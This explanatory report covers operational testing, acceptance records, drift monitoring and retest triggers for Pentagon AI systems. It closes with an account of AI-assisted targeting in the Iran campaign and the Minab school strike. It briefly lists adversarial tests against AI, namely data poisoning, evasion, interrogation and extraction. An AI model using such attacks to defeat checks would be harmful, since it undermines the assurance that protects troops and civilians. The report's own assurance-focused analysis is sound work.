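At the Pentagon, test organisations report what they found, and a senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the programme may proceed. To decide which uses to allow, that official needs to know which conditions the testers covered, how certain the results are, and what staff should do when conditions change.

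### What US rules ask for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main US rules for this stage. It governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which means testing them with typical users in realistic conditions. The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. Only the testers have access to the fourth, which must resemble real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include cases unlike the training data.

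Withholding the data stops a developer from training to the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will contain surprises. The manual tells testers to use pre-existing scenarios, such as the Pentagon's defence planning scenarios, and these contain the planners' assumptions about the enemy. An attack like Van Riper's swarm of small boats in Millennium Challenge would be in the test only if somebody had added it. The withheld set is supposed to grow over time, so testers can add such moves after each exercise.

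The manual also requires testers to attack the AI itself through data poisoning, evasion (feeding it deceptive inputs), interrogation (questioning it to learn about it) and extraction (pulling information out of it). They must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, including when the system leaves its expected performance envelope. A trial with unannounced failures would establish that, but the manual sets no pass mark, so testers could comply even by reporting that staff noticed one fault in ten.

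The manual's largest gap is its scope. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers software that labels a vehicle in a drone image, but not a planner that learned by playing against itself or a language model that drafts courses of action. The excluded systems still need operational testing under the Pentagon's general rules, but there are no AI-specific procedures for them. Kane and Chaudhry, two commentators writing in August 2026, found that Pentagon policy had still not caught up with generative models.

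Guidance for earlier tests, which look for faults during design, has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that exhaustive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input, and because developers keep changing the software. It recommends involving testers from the start and using mathematical proofs where possible. It treats rule-based and search-based programs as ordinary software, so a planner like CADET would get standard software tests. It leaves generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later releases.

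Britain and NATO have broader rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, issued in November 2024, applies throughout a system's life and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing within well-defined use cases and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Testing by use case matters because a system may merit approval for one use but not another.

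### An acceptance record

A short acceptance record should list the permitted use of the system under each tested condition, because a single verdict of "fit for use" would discard most of what the testers learned. The example below is invented and covers the river brigade's planning system. The commander will accept an average avoidable loss of at most 3 points. The fifth column gives the change in sound decisions per 100 when staffs use the system.

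| Condition | Scenarios | Average avoidable loss | 95% upper bound | Change for staffs | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports arrive within an hour | 400 | 0.9 | 1.7 | +18 | Allowed |
| Up to 25% of reports missing | 400 | 1.8 | 2.6 | +10 | Allowed |
| Reports 1 to 4 hours old | 100 | 2.2 | 3.8 | +5 | Cross-check: a newer report must confirm the enemy reserve's position |
| Two sources contradict each other | 400 | 1.9 | 2.7 | −9 | Cross-check: staff read both reports before they see the plan |
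| More than 25% of reports missing (tested at 50%) | 400 | 5.5 | 6.3 | −8 | Banned: staff plan by hand |

The official should compare the limit with the upper bound, not with the average. For n scenarios whose losses have a standard deviation of s, the bound is roughly

average + 1.645 × s / √n

and s is 10 points here. With late reports the system's average of 2.2 is within the limit, but 100 scenarios are too few to be confident that the true figure is too. If the average stayed the same, about 425 scenarios would bring the bound down to 3.0, and the brigade could drop the cross-check.

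When reports contradict each other, the software passes but the staffs do worse, perhaps because the recommended plan draws their attention to one version of events. With only 12 plans for each method, the 9-point fall could easily be due to chance, but it still justifies the precaution of reading two reports, which takes a few minutes.

Software can detect every condition in the table, so the screen can show the current permission and an officer under fire doesn't have to look it up. Deception and surprise need different treatment. Suppose the testers also planted false reports that left a detectable clue, and the system lost an average of 8 points. A ban on using the system during a deception would not work, because the staff may not recognise the deception. The record needs a standing rule instead, such as a requirement that two sources of separate origin agree before the brigade commits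 its own reserve. The testers then repeat the deception scenarios with the rule in force. If the upper bound on the loss is still above 3 points, the system shouldn't advise on that decision.

The commander set a minimum average score of 20 for surprise, meaning cases where the enemy's reserve is somewhere unexpected. If the system fails this test, it should be limited to tasks such as sorting reports. The commander cannot rely on any cross-check to make up for the failure, because the staff may be just as surprised as the system.

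The record should also name the exact software version, the sensors and data feeds it used, the instructions in any language model's prompt, the fallback, the official who approved the system and an expiry date. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the system in the headquarters is still the one that passed testing.

### Watching the system in service

DoD Manual 5000.101 requires a monitoring plan and timely detection of data drift (distribution shift that develops over time). It also requires support for automatic alerts and for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode.

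The simplest alarm compares current inputs with those in the tests. Suppose 60 per cent of the brigade's reports came from drones during testing. In a week with 200 reports, that share would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound if the share fell below about 50 per cent or rose above about 70 per cent. It would give a false warning in roughly one week in 370. A system that watched 50 independent measures this way would give a false warning about every eight weeks, which is probably tolerable.

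This alarm would catch the loss of the drones but not an enemy who used the same vehicles in a new way. To detect that, the staff has to compare the system's predictions with what the enemy later did. Suppose 10 per cent of predictions were wrong in testing, and a second alarm sounds if at least 10 of the next 50 are wrong. A system still working normally would set it off about 2 per cent of the time. But if the error rate doubled to 20 per cent, the alarm would have only a 56 per cent chance of sounding. At two predictions a day, it would take 25 days to collect all 50, which may be too late.

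Single events should therefore trigger a review as well, including any attack to which the system had given a probability of under 1 per cent and any recommendation that contributed to deaths among civilians or friendly troops. One such attack may be bad luck, but replaying the inputs takes only a few hours.

Returning to an earlier version fixes a bad update but doesn't help when the enemy has changed, because the older version has had even less exposure to the new behaviour. In that case, a safer mode is more useful, such as one that lists possible enemy positions without ranking plans. The earlier version also needs its own current acceptance record. If the brigade has since added a radar, for example, the old software may never have processed its reports.

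Reverting to an earlier model may be impossible when a language model runs on a vendor's computers, because the vendor can withdraw the old one. The buyer should settle this in the contract. Under the manual, test organisations already advise on contract terms that give them access to trained models, training data and the developer's computing environment.

### What should trigger a retest

The manual leaves each programme to write its own retest criteria, but it mentions new sensors, new data feeds, changed threats, updated models and models compressed for different hardware. A programme could turn these into a list:

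| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model, including a vendor's update | Every row of the acceptance record |
| New sensor or data feed | Loss and falsification of its reports, alone and with other faults |
| Same model compressed for smaller hardware | All software tests |
| New screen layout or new type of user | Trial with operators |
| New enemy tactic or weapon | New scenarios, then an automated search for worse versions |
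| Drift alarm or serious incident | Replay of the logged inputs, then the affected rows |
| Expiry date | Fresh scenarios from the withheld set |

Retesting on the same withheld scenarios gradually makes them a less reliable test, even if the developer never sees them. The highest-scoring of several versions may have scored well partly by luck, as with the best of the DASH 3 tools. If 20 versions are each right 80 per cent of the time, the best would typically score about 87 per cent on 100 scenarios. Testers can avoid this by limiting submissions and running the chosen version on scenarios they have never used before.

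An update can also introduce new failures while reducing the total. Suppose the old version failed 10 of 200 scenarios and the new one fails 6, but the old version passed 5 of those 6. The staff has learned to check for the old failures, so it may miss the new ones. The retest report should list the scenarios that changed from pass to fail, and operators should practise on them before the update reaches the headquarters.

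US programme offices have little guidance on these decisions. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. At each step they recorded whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support. The core guidance gave little or no support on what should trigger retraining and how to manage falling performance, and supplementary documents filled only some of the gaps. Because the exercise examined only the guidance, it does not show that real programmes neglect this work.

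The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300, so the survey points to a possible problem but doesn't show how common it is.

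### The dispute over speed

While testers were asking for more checks after each change, Pentagon policy moved towards making changes faster. The *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements set by policy rather than law. Much of DoD Manual 5000.101 is policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it.

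*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) adds that the strategy left practical instructions to future guidance. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline. It made assurance, the work of showing that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but made no office responsible for it and provided no money.

There is a serious case for speed. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the policy, think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, and argue that military advantage depends on how widely a force adopts a technology. Fast projects can also include operators from the start. CDAO claims that its Swarm Forge project took new drone capabilities from development to use with trained operators in 90 days, but its account gives no test results.

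Testing also delays the benefit of a better system. Suppose the current planning system is right 85 per cent of the time, a new one is right 90 per cent of the time, and a headquarters makes 60 requests a month. Testing the new system for three months before fielding it would mean 9 fewer sound recommendations than fielding it at once. But suppose the new system might have a hidden fault that cuts its accuracy to 60 per cent and takes three months of use to discover. If it does, fielding it at once would mean 45 fewer sound recommendations than keeping the current system for those three months. If testing would certainly find the fault, fielding at once gives more sound recommendations on average only when the chance of the fault is below 9 in 54, or about 17 per cent.

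That threshold applies only if all errors are equally harmful. If the fault's errors are ten times as harmful as ordinary ones, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. Much of the dispute is about how likely a hidden fault is and how much harm it would do, and neither side has published good estimates of either for planning systems.

Kane and Chaudhry's evidence on faults is mixed. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from April 2025, so it tested old models, and recalling facts from memory is a different task from analysing supplied reports. Their point about trust is more relevant. They argue that operators learn not to trust a model, and work around it, if nobody has mapped its failures. Operators seem likely to react this way only to mistakes they can recognise.

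The Pentagon also needs enough people to do the tests. On 1 May 2026 it increased the number of frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, a full evaluation would have to start about every 11 days.

Meanwhile the department has shrunk the office that oversees operational testing. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year and a more efficient force. Staffing later partly recovered. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025, so the order would have raised the load from about 1.4 programmes per civilian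 post to nearly 6, not counting military staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more programmes than they could handle, some outside their expertise. Those staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in saying so, but they are also well placed to know. GAO's findings cover weapons in general, not only AI.

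Automation could make up for some of the lost capacity. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for a "harness", a standard set of software that could test any vendor's model as soon as it appeared. Michael Peck, a Defense News correspondent, reports that the harness would simulate degraded networks, carry out automated attacks, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. These comparisons would include the one missing from DASH's published results. But the announcement was a request for proposals, not evidence that a working harness exists.

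Even a good harness would speed up software tests more than trials with people. If each of the 6,480 simulated battles in the brigade's test plan took 30 seconds, one machine could run them all in about 54 hours, well within 30 days. Trials with people can take much longer, as with the RAID experiments, which took about four weeks each. A 30-day deadline therefore leaves time for one small operator trial, and only if the scenarios, staffs and judges are ready before the model comes out.

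The 30-day target for adoption leaves much less time to investigate a failure, fix it and test again. The sensible compromise is to permit more uses as the evidence grows. After a few days of software tests, staff could use a new model to summarise reports whose originals they can check. They could use it to recommend courses of action only after an operator trial, and would use the old version for that until then. This would meet the target without allowing every use on day 30.

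The second GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, suggests that the Pentagon is having trouble keeping up with its own plans. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April. The division in charge had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

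Six of the 10 project officials told GAO that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, KJZZ reports. Identifying risks is not necessarily a bad sign, since a team that has found none may not have looked. The misalignment is harder to excuse, but most of the projects had at least begun to follow the tenets, which come from a memo and don't bind projects as a formal instruction would.

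According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. GAO also argued that responsible practices speed up adoption. That is plausible where they prevent rework, but the survey did not compare the speed of projects that followed the tenets with that of projects that didn't.

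### AI in the Iran campaign and the Minab strike

US Central Command used AI for targeting from the first day of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. They also cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure how much the system and its users produced, but not how many targets were correct or how many recommendations staff rejected.

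On that first day, at least two air strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, while it was in session. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), citing Drop Site News, reports that at least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Frankel (2026) writes in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* that it was the deadliest reported strike of the war.

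The US government at first denied striking the area, and President Trump blamed Iran without evidence. According to WBOI, NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible.

The best available account of how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to NDTV's summary of that account, *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, the school stood on land that a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had once occupied. The school had been there for almost ten years, but the US record still listed the site as a Guards facility. Staff fed that record into Maven with other potential targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials also said that some people in Central Command relied too much on the AI. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence,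 outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

If this account is right, the bad input was an extremely late report, and nobody had to deceive the system. Software can read the date on a record, so the acceptance record could have barred any strike recommendation based on an old entry until an analyst had checked a recent image. No public evidence shows whether Maven had such a rule or whether anyone had tested the system with outdated records.

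The speed of the campaign may not explain the failure either. Planners were choosing the first day's targets before the war began, so they had some time to check them. Even 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working one eight-hour shift, a large but not impossible number for a command preparing for war.

It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. Outdated records can cause such a strike on their own, as in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on databases that had not recorded its new address. Maven may have made the error more likely by making an old record look like a fresh recommendation, or it may only have passed on a mistake that people would have made anyway. Investigators could test this by giving the same records to experienced targeting staffs with and without the system.

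David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI. His statement doesn't settle how much the AI contributed, and a human who makes the decision can still rely on AI too much. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

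Public accounts establish that Central Command used Claude in the campaign, but not whether Claude processed the Minab record. They also don't reveal what the analysts saw on their screens, whether newer imagery was available to them, how long anyone spent on the target, or how many other targets had similar errors. The imagery matters most for judging the software. If the system could access a recent picture of the school, it had enough information to avoid the error. If not, the first failure was in collecting intelligence, though the age of the record should still have prompted a check.

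The Pentagon's full investigation could answer some of these questions. It began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. In October the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. A House bill would require the department to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. Test organisations need the logs and findings sooner, because the same software is still in use and its next retest should include this case.
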